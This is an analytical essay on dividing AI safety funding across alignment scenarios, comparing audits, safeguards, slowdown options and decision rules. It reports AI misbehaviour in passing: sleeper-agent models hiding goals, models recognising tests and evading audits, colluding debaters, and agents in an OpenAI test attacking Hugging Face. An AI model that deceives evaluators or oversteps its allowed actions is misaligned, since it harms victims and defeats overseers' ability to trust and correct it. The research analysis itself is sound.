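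A narrow package of rules, audits and vetoes plausibly dominates doing nothing. Forethought accepts that strict rules could make researchers less productive, but this loss is probably small compared with the danger. A package that also keeps development dispersed probably doesn't dominate doing nothing. If dispersal makes the package do twice as much harm in the hard scenario as it does good in each of the other two, its expected value is positive only when the chance of hard alignment is below one third. A funder who considers any chance from 15% to 60% credible could not call that package robustly positive.

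Little evidence supports these judgements. Forethought cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. These support the claim that secret loyalties are possible, but they don't show that the safeguards would work. A powerful leader might remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that other powerful people could resist this, and that many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose.

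### AI tools for reasoning and negotiation

If AI could help people weigh evidence, forecast a policy's results and find terms rivals would accept, it might be useful in every alignment scenario. If alignment is easy, people still have to agree on who may use powerful systems and for what. In the middle scenario, developers need to share what they learn about safety. If alignment is hard, rivals may need to agree to stop.

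Forethought supports part of this idea. It recommends giving the public access to AI capabilities in strategy, forecasting and persuasion wherever possible, because most of them seem beneficial and a single group with exclusive access could use them to gain power.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a problem that such tools might help with. Companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and say little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which each would file plans in advance, stating what would trigger action and what they would do. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. AI could plausibly help compare the plans, and could test them against many more scenarios than people have time to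 consider.

Mengesha also cites experiments on games in which players contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. Contributions collapse when players don't know where the threshold for catastrophe lies or how bad the catastrophe would be, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position because they disagree about which capabilities are dangerous. Tools that helped them agree on a threshold might make cooperation easier, but the experiments didn't test such tools.

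The same abilities could also be used to manipulate people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

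The human persuaders had strong incentives to win. They included professional canvassers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with control (points) |
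|---|---:|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 to 14 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an individual estimate above the AI average.

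AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

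The last experiment measured behaviour. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. These results are reassuring about lasting changes in public opinion, but less so about negotiation, where persuasion only has to last until the other side signs.

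The study supports the claim that AI can persuade, but it doesn't show that a tool designed to help a group reason would manipulate anyone. The AI systems were instructed to persuade strangers of one side of an argument. In a negotiation, both sides might have AI, or a neutral mediator might run it. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone has equal access, the company supplying the AI could gain influence by deciding which positions its models will argue for. The tools could then increase the concentration of power that the first proposal is meant to prevent.

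They also note that the benefits depend on what AI persuasion replaces, because much political advocacy is already misleading. Similarly, if companies will build persuasive AI anyway, a funder of negotiation tools is responsible only for the harm its grant adds. Limiting the length and speed of replies might reduce that harm but could also make the tools less useful, since people in the experiment felt they had learned less from the limited version.

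If alignment is hard, the tools may be deceptive, and a deceptive adviser in talks about halting AI could do more damage than no adviser. General-purpose tools therefore probably fail the dominance test. They could still do enough good in the easy and middle scenarios to satisfy a funder with a modest threshold. Tools that do a narrow job people can check, such as finding contradictions between two emergency plans, have a better chance of passing the stricter tests.

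### Outside audits and reporting duties

State transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. The Decoder reports that Anthropic supported both laws and Illinois's SB 315, which the publication also describes as a transparency bill.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now thinks transparency is insufficient. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, calls for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. According to The Decoder, the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

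In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators". These are outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would adopt the same approach. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November, and proposes requiring them by law.

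Both Forethought and Amodei recommend outside audits. Forethought wants auditors to find loyalties that a company's leaders have deliberately hidden, while Amodei is more concerned with carelessness and with systems that escape control. Audits may therefore help across scenarios, because an evaluator with good access could look for misuse and misalignment at the same time.

If alignment is easy, evaluators can catch careless mistakes and broken promises. In the middle scenario, they might use their access to the training process to find problems that tests of the finished model would miss. If alignment is hard, they may be unable to tell what a model is trying to do, but they can still watch the company. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows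 the practices it claims to. They could report, for example, that managers had ignored a warning.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that developers need this help. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

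METR's investigation is evidence that outsiders can reconstruct what went wrong when they have access. But the victim had already noticed the attack, so there was an obvious warning sign. The investigation is much weaker evidence about whether evaluators would detect a system waiting for a better opportunity.

The harm from a clean report depends on how much people trust it. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 80% of dangerous systems, a clean report reduces the chance of danger to about 5%. If dangerous systems are good at hiding and the audit catches only 10%, the chance is still about 18%. A government that assumes 5% when the correct figure is 18% will underestimate the danger almost fourfold, and may allow a system it would have stopped without the audit. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra more often showed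 signs of recognising tests makes this mistake easier to imagine.

An audit can also give false assurance by checking a company against a poor standard. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, an evaluator could truthfully report that Anthropic had kept every promise, and the danger could still be high. A company can also withdraw its voluntary commitments when an evaluator becomes inconvenient.

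Critics of the laws worry more about cost. According to Lawfare, Amodei argues that SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare small companies because they apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, but startups dispute how much this protects them. If alignment is easy, unnecessary tests could also delay useful products. Reporting duties alone would probably cause little delay, while an agency with the power to block models could cause much more.

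Real audits probably don't dominate doing nothing, because clean reports can mislead. Their expected value is probably positive over a wide range of probabilities if evaluators state clearly what they cannot detect. Their regret is harder to judge because it depends on whether anyone can act on the findings. In the hard scenario, an accurate warning is worth much less if no one has the power to stop the project.

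### The ability to slow development

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the industry (Fortune, 2026). The signatories ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

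Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's signatories want the means to slow down and are not asking for a slowdown now. Reece (2026) quotes the letter's argument that society "may need the option to buy time". Using the option could prevent a disaster if alignment is hard. If alignment is easy, governments could leave it unused and lose little beyond what they spent preparing it.

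The robustness of the option to halt depends on when governments would use it. Suppose a halt is worth 20 if alignment is hard and −10 if it is easy, preparing for one subtracts 0.5, and we ignore the middle scenario. If governments would call a halt in 70% of hard cases but only 10% of easy ones, preparation is worth 13.5 if alignment is hard and −1.5 if it is easy. Preparation then has positive expected value whenever the chance of hard alignment is above 10%. If governments could not tell the cases apart and would halt in 40% of each, that chance would have to be above 37.5%. Better evidence about danger therefore makes the option more robust, and audits could provide some of that evidence.

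Amodei's September essay proposes that companies improve AI more slowly, rather than halt, and use the time for alignment work. He dismissed earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack convinced him that a more capable group of agents could be catastrophic. He fears that such a group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

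Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. This is most plausible in the middle scenario, where researchers could make progress in that time. At level 8 or above on Martin's scale, a year or two might only postpone the disaster. The invented payoff of 12 for readiness to halt depended on governments being able to stop development for as long as necessary. In his November essay, Amodei calls a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable, so a funder cannot assume that money spent on his proposal also buys the ability to halt.

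The pauses of 2026 provide some evidence about what is feasible. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some training in August. The Associated Press reported a broader pause in September, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. By mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Fortune reports that government export controls also led to the complete suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks.

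These cases suggest that companies can briefly interrupt their own work and that a government can cut off access to a model. They don't show that rivals would slow down together or that anyone could verify it if they did. Suspending access to a finished model doesn't stop its developer from building the next one.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies have trouble slowing down alone. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if neither does. If only one slows down, it gains 0 and the other gains 4. Each company gains 1 more by continuing, whatever its rival does, but if both continue, each gets 1 instead of 3. A penalty of more than 1 for continuing would make slowing down the better choice, if someone could detect violations. Amodei says embedded evaluators are the key to verifying any commitment to slow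 down.

Mengesha points out that the benefits of a safer industry are spread across society, while the costs fall on the companies that slow down or maintain emergency capacity, so each company has an incentive to leave the work to others. Amodei adds that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

Governments have their own reasons to refuse. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want to keep the American lead and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

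If only the leading developers slow down, each year they add before reaching a dangerous capability shortens their lead by a year. Suppose they are one year from that capability and halve their pace, so they reach it in two years. A rival that started a year behind them and continues at full speed also reaches it in two years, perhaps with weaker safeguards. This loss is tolerable if rivals are far behind, as Romero thinks China is, but much more serious if the lead is only a few months.

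Slowing down could also concentrate power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position might favour rules that preserve its lead, even if its concern is sincere.

Elon Musk, who runs another AI developer, has suggested a version that could make this worse. According to Outlook India, he thinks research is unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A few executives would then have exclusive access to the strongest AI, which is one of the dangers Forethought describes.

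If alignment is easy, delay clearly does harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and says his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Slowing down therefore fails the dominance test. Preparing to slow down comes closer to passing, but it could still lead to an unnecessary halt or make companies rush to finish before limits begin. The largest regret from preparing may be small if the hard scenario has by far the most at stake and preparation would let governments stop for long enough.

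### The four proposals compared

The next table compares each proposal with doing nothing, except in the regret column, which compares it with the other three. To count as "good enough", a proposal must noticeably reduce danger in at least two of the three scenarios. J marks an entry that rests on judgement, and E+J marks one that rests partly on evidence, such as the persuasion experiments or OpenAI's findings about models that recognise tests. No entry rests on evidence alone, because no one has observed any of these proposals working on AI more capable than people.

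| Proposal | Dominance | Robustly positive expected value | Low regret | Good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against seizure of power | Plausible for rules, audits and vetoes; not for dispersed development (J) | Plausible for the narrow package; doubtful for the wider one (J) | Doubtful if a halt would have prevented disaster (J) | Yes, in the easy and middle scenarios (J) |
| AI tools for reasoning and negotiation | No for general tools; possible for narrow ones (E+J) | Unclear (J) | Unclear (J) | Perhaps, in the easy and middle scenarios (J) |
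| Outside audits and reporting duties | No, if dangerous systems can hide and people trust clean reports (E+J) | Probable, if evaluators are open about what they can't detect (J) | Depends on whether anyone can act on the findings (J) | Yes, in the easy and middle scenarios (E+J) |
| Ability to slow development | No (J) | Plausible if governments can recognise danger (J) | Plausible if the hard scenario has the most at stake and a halt can last (J) | Plausible in the middle and hard scenarios (J) |

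## How each notion divides a budget

How a funder should split money among several proposals depends on the funder's notion of robustness and on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls. The examples below reuse the invented table. In the easy, middle and hard scenarios, training methods score 2, 10 and −4, readiness to halt scores −3, 3 and 12, safeguards score 9, 5 and 0, and audits score 3 throughout.

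### Constant returns

A portfolio divides one budget among several interventions. Under constant returns, its expected value can't exceed that of spending the whole budget on the best one. A funder who maximises expected value therefore puts everything into one intervention.

If the three scenarios are equally likely, safeguards have the highest expected value, at 4.67. If the probabilities of easy, middle and hard alignment are 20%, 60% and 20%, training methods have the highest, at 5.6. Moving ten percentage points from the middle scenario to the hard one puts readiness to halt first, at 4.5. This small change in the funder's beliefs moves the whole budget. Choosing either of the other two interventions would lose little on average, because safeguards are worth 4.3 and training methods 4.2 under the same probabilities. But if alignment is hard, readiness to halt gains 12 and training methods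 lose 4.

Minimax regret splits the budget evenly between safeguards and readiness to halt. If a share *s* goes to safeguards and the rest to readiness to halt, the regret is 12(1 − *s*) in the easy scenario, 7 − 2*s* in the middle one and 12*s* in the hard one. At *s* = ½ all three equal 6, compared with a largest regret of 9 for audits alone. Adding audits or training methods can't reduce the largest regret below 6. Averaged over the easy and hard scenarios, regret is 6 for both safeguards and readiness to halt, but 7.5 for audits and 11.5 for training methods. Any money spent on the latter two raises the portfolio's average above 6, so its regret exceeds 6 in at least one of those scenarios.

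A funder who wants the best guaranteed payoff chooses shares that make the payoff equal in all three scenarios. Those shares are about 60% for safeguards, 37% for readiness to halt and 2% for training methods, close to the earlier 60/40 mix.

| Rule | Training | Halt | Safeguards | Audits | Payoffs (easy, middle, hard) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Expected value, equal probabilities | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 9, 5, 0 |
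| Expected value, 20%, 60%, 20% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2, 10, −4 |
| Expected value, 20%, 50%, 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | −3, 3, 12 |
| Minimax regret | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3, 4, 6 |
| Best guaranteed payoff | 2% | 37% | 60% | 0% | 4.4, 4.4, 4.4 |

Audits, which looked the most robust when a funder had to choose one project, receive nothing under any of these rules.

The economist Charles Manski has studied the same problem for a planner who divides a population between two treatments, A and B. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the share for B that minimises the largest regret as

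(*U*_B − *L*_A) / [(*U*_B − *L*_A) + (*U*_A − *L*_B)],

where *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest benefits each treatment might have. The top line is the most by which B could beat A. If A is safeguards, with payoffs from 0 to 9, and B is readiness to halt, with payoffs from −3 to 12, the formula gives 12/24, or half. According to Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, minimax regret always divides the population when the best policy is uncertain, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to doing so.

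In Manski's example, however, a planner who wants the best guaranteed result gives everyone the same treatment. The two treatments can both have their worst outcomes at the same time, so mixing them offers no protection. The worst payoffs in the table are −4, −3, 0 and 3. If they could all occur together, the whole budget should go to audits. They can't, because the scenario that is worst for safeguards is the best for readiness to halt. The case for the mix therefore depends on safeguards and readiness to halt failing in different scenarios.

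Knowing something about the scenarios' probabilities may not change how the budget is divided. If each scenario has a probability between 15% and 60%, choosing the portfolio with the highest worst-case expected value gives the same shares as choosing the one with the highest guaranteed payoff. When the probabilities are about 20%, 51% and 29%, the three specialised interventions each have an expected value of 4.37, so no portfolio can have a higher worst-case expected value as long as those probabilities remain credible.

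Dominance over doing nothing excludes only some mixes. A mix of safeguards and readiness to halt passes whenever safeguards get at least a quarter of the money. Training methods must be combined with something that gains in the hard scenario, and spending a third as much on readiness to halt is enough. Robustly positive expected value excludes even less. With the same limits of 15% and 60%, a budget devoted mainly to training methods passes if slightly more than 5% goes to readiness to halt.

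Satisficing depends on the threshold, as before. A mix of safeguards and readiness to halt reaches a payoff of 4 in all three scenarios if safeguards get between 58% and 67% of the budget. No mix reaches 6 in all three, but some reach it in both the easy and middle scenarios, the only pair for which this is possible. Spending two thirds on safeguards and one third on training methods does so, but it loses 1.3 if alignment is hard. A funder who raised the threshold from 4 to 6 would give up on the hard scenario.

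Rethink Priorities, which researches how to do the most good, suggests that people who can't settle on one rule may want to divide resources proportionally among the reasonable approaches. Giving equal weight to three rules (expected value with equal probabilities, minimax regret and the best guaranteed payoff) would put about 70% of the budget into safeguards, 29% into readiness to halt and 1% into training methods.

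### Hedging with projects that might do harm

A portfolio can be robustly positive even if none of its parts is. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (St Jules, 2020) illustrates this with three kinds of charity, each of which helps one group and might harm the others. Saving human lives, for example, could increase the number of farmed animals. St Jules gives a range for the expected effect of one unit of spending on each group.

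| Spending | People | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 unit on global health | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| 1 unit on farmed animals | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| 1 unit on wild animals | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1, 4 and 5 units respectively | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Each charity might harm some group, but together they help all three groups even in the worst case. For farmed animals, the lowest value is −300 + 4 × 100 − 5 × 10 = 50. St Jules concludes that people should judge portfolios rather than single projects. He thinks consequentialists must avoid a portfolio if another is better on some plausible view and no worse on any. He considers it more a personal preference to choose a portfolio that beats doing nothing on every plausible view.

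In a comment, Nicolas Mace objected that the hedge is unnecessary if the effects on the three groups can be added on one scale. Let *w*ᵢ be the spending on project *i*, and *a*ᵢⱼ its worst effect on group *j*. If the portfolio does no harm to any group, then adding up over the groups gives

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.

At least one project's total, the part in brackets, must therefore be zero or more. In the example, the totals are −250 for global health, −10 for farmed animals and 80 for wild animals. Spending all ten units on wild animals would guarantee 800, while the hedged portfolio guarantees 110. Mace asked why anyone would prefer the portfolio, and doubted that hedging could solve the problem of cluelessness, since it works only if one of the projects is already known to be better than nothing.

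St Jules accepted this for his illustration, but replied that people may be unable to put the groups on one scale, for instance because they don't know how to weigh a chicken's suffering against a person's. He also pointed out that the worst cases might not happen together. If project A's effect is between −1 and 2, and project B's effect is always 1 minus A's, either could do harm alone, but together they always do 1 unit of good. He called such perfect cancellation unrealistic, but wondered whether a less exact version might occur.

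In the invented table, a portfolio with 70% on training methods and 30% on readiness to halt is a hedge. It scores 0.5, 7.9 and 0.8 in the three scenarios, so it beats doing nothing in every scenario, although neither project does so alone. The payoffs are all on one scale, but Mace's argument doesn't apply because the two projects have their worst cases in different scenarios. A funder with definite probabilities for the scenarios would still do at least as well by putting everything into one of the projects. The hedge is useful to a funder who can't say which project that is.

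A real hedge depends on estimates that may be wrong. A commenter on St Jules's post estimated that giving about $600 to campaigns for farmed animals would offset the harm to animals from saving one human life, and suggested splitting donations five to one. St Jules liked the approach but worried that campaigns to move hens out of cages might do more harm than good, because more hens die in cage-free systems. Likewise, an AI safety funder who balances training methods with readiness to halt has to be right that halting would help if alignment is hard.

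### Diminishing returns

Now suppose returns diminish, with each payoff growing as the square root of spending, so that a quarter of the budget achieves half the payoff. If *E*ᵢ is the expected value of spending everything on intervention *i* and *x*ᵢ is its share of the budget, the portfolio's expected value is Σ *E*ᵢ√*x*ᵢ. This is highest when an extra dollar would add the same expected value to any intervention, which makes each share proportional to *E*ᵢ². With equal probabilities, *E*ᵢ² is about 7.1 for training methods, 16 for readiness to halt, 21.8 for safeguards and 9 for audits.

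| Rule | Training | Halt | Safeguards | Audits | Payoffs (easy, middle, hard) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Expected value, equal probabilities | 13% | 30% | 40% | 17% | 6.0, 9.7, 6.3 |
| Minimax regret | 2% | 38% | 41% | 18% | 5.5, 7.8, 8.2 |
| Best guaranteed payoff | 0% | 22% | 59% | 19% | 6.8, 6.8, 6.8 |

The three rules now agree much more closely, and audits get between 17% and 19% of the budget under each. The change in beliefs that moved the whole budget from training methods to readiness to halt now only cuts the share for training methods from 41% to 27% and raises the share for readiness to halt from 17% to 31%.

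If returns diminish this fast, the exact shares also matter less. With equal probabilities, giving each intervention a quarter of the budget has an expected value of 7.17, about 2% below the best possible 7.34.

However, the audits' share results partly from the formula. A square-root curve is so steep at the start that every project with a positive expected value gets something. The calculation also assumes that harm grows with the square root of spending, but a wrongly timed halt might do its full damage as soon as governments have enough money to order one. Rethink Priorities says the rates at which returns diminish are hard to estimate.

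### Matching effort to probabilities

Another rule is to spread researchers across levels of difficulty in proportion to the probability of each. If alignment has a 20% chance of being easy, a 30% chance of being moderately difficult and a 50% chance of being hard, half of researchers would work on methods for the hard scenario.

This is optimal under three conditions. Returns must be logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount. A given proportional increase in effort must be worth the same in every scenario. And each piece of work must help in only one scenario. Let *p*ₛ be the probability of scenario *s*, *x*ₛ the share of effort designed for it, and *k*ₛ the stakes, meaning how much a proportional increase in that effort is worth if the scenario occurs. The funder then maximises

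Σ *p*ₛ*k*ₛ ln *x*ₛ.

An extra unit of effort on scenario *s* adds *p*ₛ*k*ₛ/*x*ₛ. This amount is the same for every scenario when *x*ₛ is proportional to *p*ₛ*k*ₛ, or to *p*ₛ alone if the stakes are equal.

Changing any of the conditions changes the result. With square-root returns, the shares are proportional to the squares of the probabilities, so the split of 20%, 30% and 50% becomes about 11%, 24% and 66%. With constant returns, the whole budget goes to the hard scenario. If returns are logarithmic but effort on the hard scenario achieves only a fifth as much, the shares become 33%, 50% and 17%. Someone who thinks alignment is probably hard, and that little can be done if it is, might therefore put most effort into easier scenarios. The rule also leaves out audits, which aren't designed for any one scenario, and any harm that work for one scenario does in another.

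Some evidence supports logarithmic returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that they are a good first approximation in fields with many different problems to solve, because people do the cheapest and most valuable work first. If so, a field whose resources grow exponentially should make steady progress. This fits the number of new drugs approved in the United States, which has grown roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries.

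But Cotton-Barratt expects higher returns at the start of a field and lower ones near its end. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows as the logarithm of the total number in mature fields, but as the square root in new ones. Research on aligning very capable AI is still young, so dividing effort in proportion to probability may put too little into the most likely scenario. Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* notes that total progress approaches a limit if lines of inquiry vary enormously in promise and people can tell which are best, although the curve looks much like a logarithmic one over a wide range of effort.

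### Techniques that fail together

Funding several projects protects against failure only if they don't all fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, where any one is enough to keep a system safe. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, ten times worse than relying on one technique with a 1% chance of failure.

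They then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version that uses AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, are all cheap and fit into current training. All three are also vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
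- Models become deceptive early in training.
- Training on a narrow bad task spreads bad behaviour to other tasks.
- Judging work is no easier than doing it.
- Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways.

Two other techniques cover most of each other's weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Dung and Mai think this could expose early deception, though the debaters might collude. They think representation engineering, which changes the concepts a model represents internally, is vulnerable to early deception but not to collusion. Only dangerous generalisation would clearly defeat both. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in training a leading general-purpose model, or that the two techniques can be combined.

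The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Some of the judgements aren't settled within the paper. For example, in their table they mark iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts for AI helpers, as free of both deception and collusion, but they write in the text that AI systems working on different parts may be prone to both.

Even a moderate shared risk greatly reduces the value of extra techniques. Suppose each technique fails 10% of the time, but half of those failures come from a condition that defeats all of them. Two techniques fail together about 5.3% of the time, and ten still fail together 5% of the time. A funder who already has one such technique would do better to add an unrelated one that fails 40% of the time, because both would then fail together 4% of the time. Dung and Mai likewise recommend often giving priority to techniques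 that fail for different reasons, even if each is less reliable.

In the payoff table, training methods are a single row with a loss in the hard scenario. Splitting that row's money among ten similar methods would leave the loss about the same. Even safeguards and readiness to halt could fail together if, for example, governments were unwilling to restrain AI companies at all. A funder who considers that likely should look for projects that don't depend on governments.

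### One donor or the whole field

A field can divide its effort when a single donor can't, or shouldn't. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a fatal disease with two possible treatments. One works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal, so each patient has to choose one. A health agency can give each treatment to half the population, which guarantees that half survive. Manski thinks there are reasonable arguments both for this and for giving everyone the same treatment in the hope of saving them all.

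The analogy with AI safety is imperfect, because patients live or die separately, while everyone shares the result of developing advanced AI. Dividing an AI safety budget can only ensure that every scenario gets some preparation, not that half the world survives.

A donor's best grants depend on what others already fund. Suppose 60 researchers work on the easy scenario, 30 on the middle one and 10 on the hard one, and a donor can pay for ten more. The donor gives the scenarios probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and assumes logarithmic returns and equal stakes. An extra researcher's value is then proportional to the scenario's probability divided by the number already working on it, which gives 0.003, 0.01 and 0.05. The hard scenario still has the highest value after the donor has added ten people there, so all ten should go to it. A donor may therefore need to concentrate grants on one scenario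 to make the whole field more balanced.

Several donors who reason this way without talking to each other can overfund one scenario. After four of them have given, 50 people work on the hard scenario, and adding a researcher there is worth no more than adding one to the middle scenario. The fifth donor should start dividing its money, but won't if it thinks it is the first.

If returns are constant, other people's grants don't affect a donor's regrets, because they add the same amount to all of the donor's options within a scenario. A donor using minimax regret would therefore split its money evenly between safeguards and readiness to halt, even if the rest of the field spent everything on safeguards. In that case, a small donor who wanted to raise the field's worst payoff would instead give everything to readiness to halt.

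St Jules doubts that a group such as the effective altruism community has a special moral reason to balance its own portfolio. He thinks moral reasons apply either to each person individually or to everyone together, and that coordinating as a community is useful only as a means. If they apply to everyone together, a donor should consider everything that companies, governments and other funders are doing, including work they wouldn't call AI safety.

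### Keeping money back

A funder can also save money until it is clearer how hard alignment is. Suppose the scenarios are equally likely and returns are constant. Spending everything now on safeguards has an expected value of 4.67. A funder who learned the true scenario before spending could choose the best intervention for it, which has an expected value of (9 + 10 + 12)/3 = 10.33. Waiting would be worthwhile even if the delay made the money about half as effective.

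Real evidence will be less reliable. The next table assumes that the evidence points to the right scenario with the probability shown, and is otherwise equally likely to point to either of the other two.

| Chance that the evidence is right | Average payoff after waiting | Loss of effectiveness that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---:|---:|
| One third (no information) | 4.67 | 0% |
| 40% | 4.87 | 4% |
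| 60% | 6.40 | 27% |
| 100% | 10.33 | 55% |

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 was compatible with several scenarios. If the evidence over the next few years is similar, the 40% row may be closer to the truth than the 60% row, and waiting would then be worthwhile only if it loses almost nothing.

Audits can be worth funding because they improve the evidence. Suppose a funder spends 10% of the budget on audits now, and this raises the chance that the later evidence is right from 40% to 60%. The funder saves the other 90%, which becomes a fifth less effective because of the delay. The expected value is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 6.4, or about 4.9, slightly more than from spending everything on safeguards now. If the 10% had gone to safeguards instead, the later evidence would have been weaker and the total only about 4.0. These figures depend on people being able to learn from the audits which scenario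 is real. The audits would be worth much less if dangerous systems showed no warning signs.

Manski makes a similar point with a second version of his disease example, in which some people fall ill immediately and others later. Dividing the first patients between the treatments shows which one works, in time to save the rest. Funders can also learn from spreading early grants, but the lesson is less clear, because a method that works on today's models may not work on much more capable ones.

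A funder who avoids probabilities can measure the value of learning by how much it reduces the largest regret. According to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), when a planner can divide a budget between two options, the smallest possible maximum regret is *M*_A*M*_B/(*M*_A + *M*_B), where *M*_A is the most by which A could beat B and *M*_B is the most by which B could beat A. For safeguards and readiness to halt, this is 12 × 12/24 = 6. Ruling out the middle scenario leaves it at 6, because it depends only on the easy and hard scenarios. Ruling out the hard scenario reduces it to 2.9, with the budget divided between safeguards and training methods, and ruling out the easy one reduces it to 4.9. Research that could rule out either extreme is therefore worth the most to this funder.

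Diminishing returns usually make it better to spend some money now and some later. Suppose that returns again follow the square-root curve, early and late grants use up separate opportunities, and the funder will know the true scenario by the later date. If delay makes the money a fifth less effective, the funder should keep about 60% for later. If delay makes it half as effective, the funder should keep about 37%.

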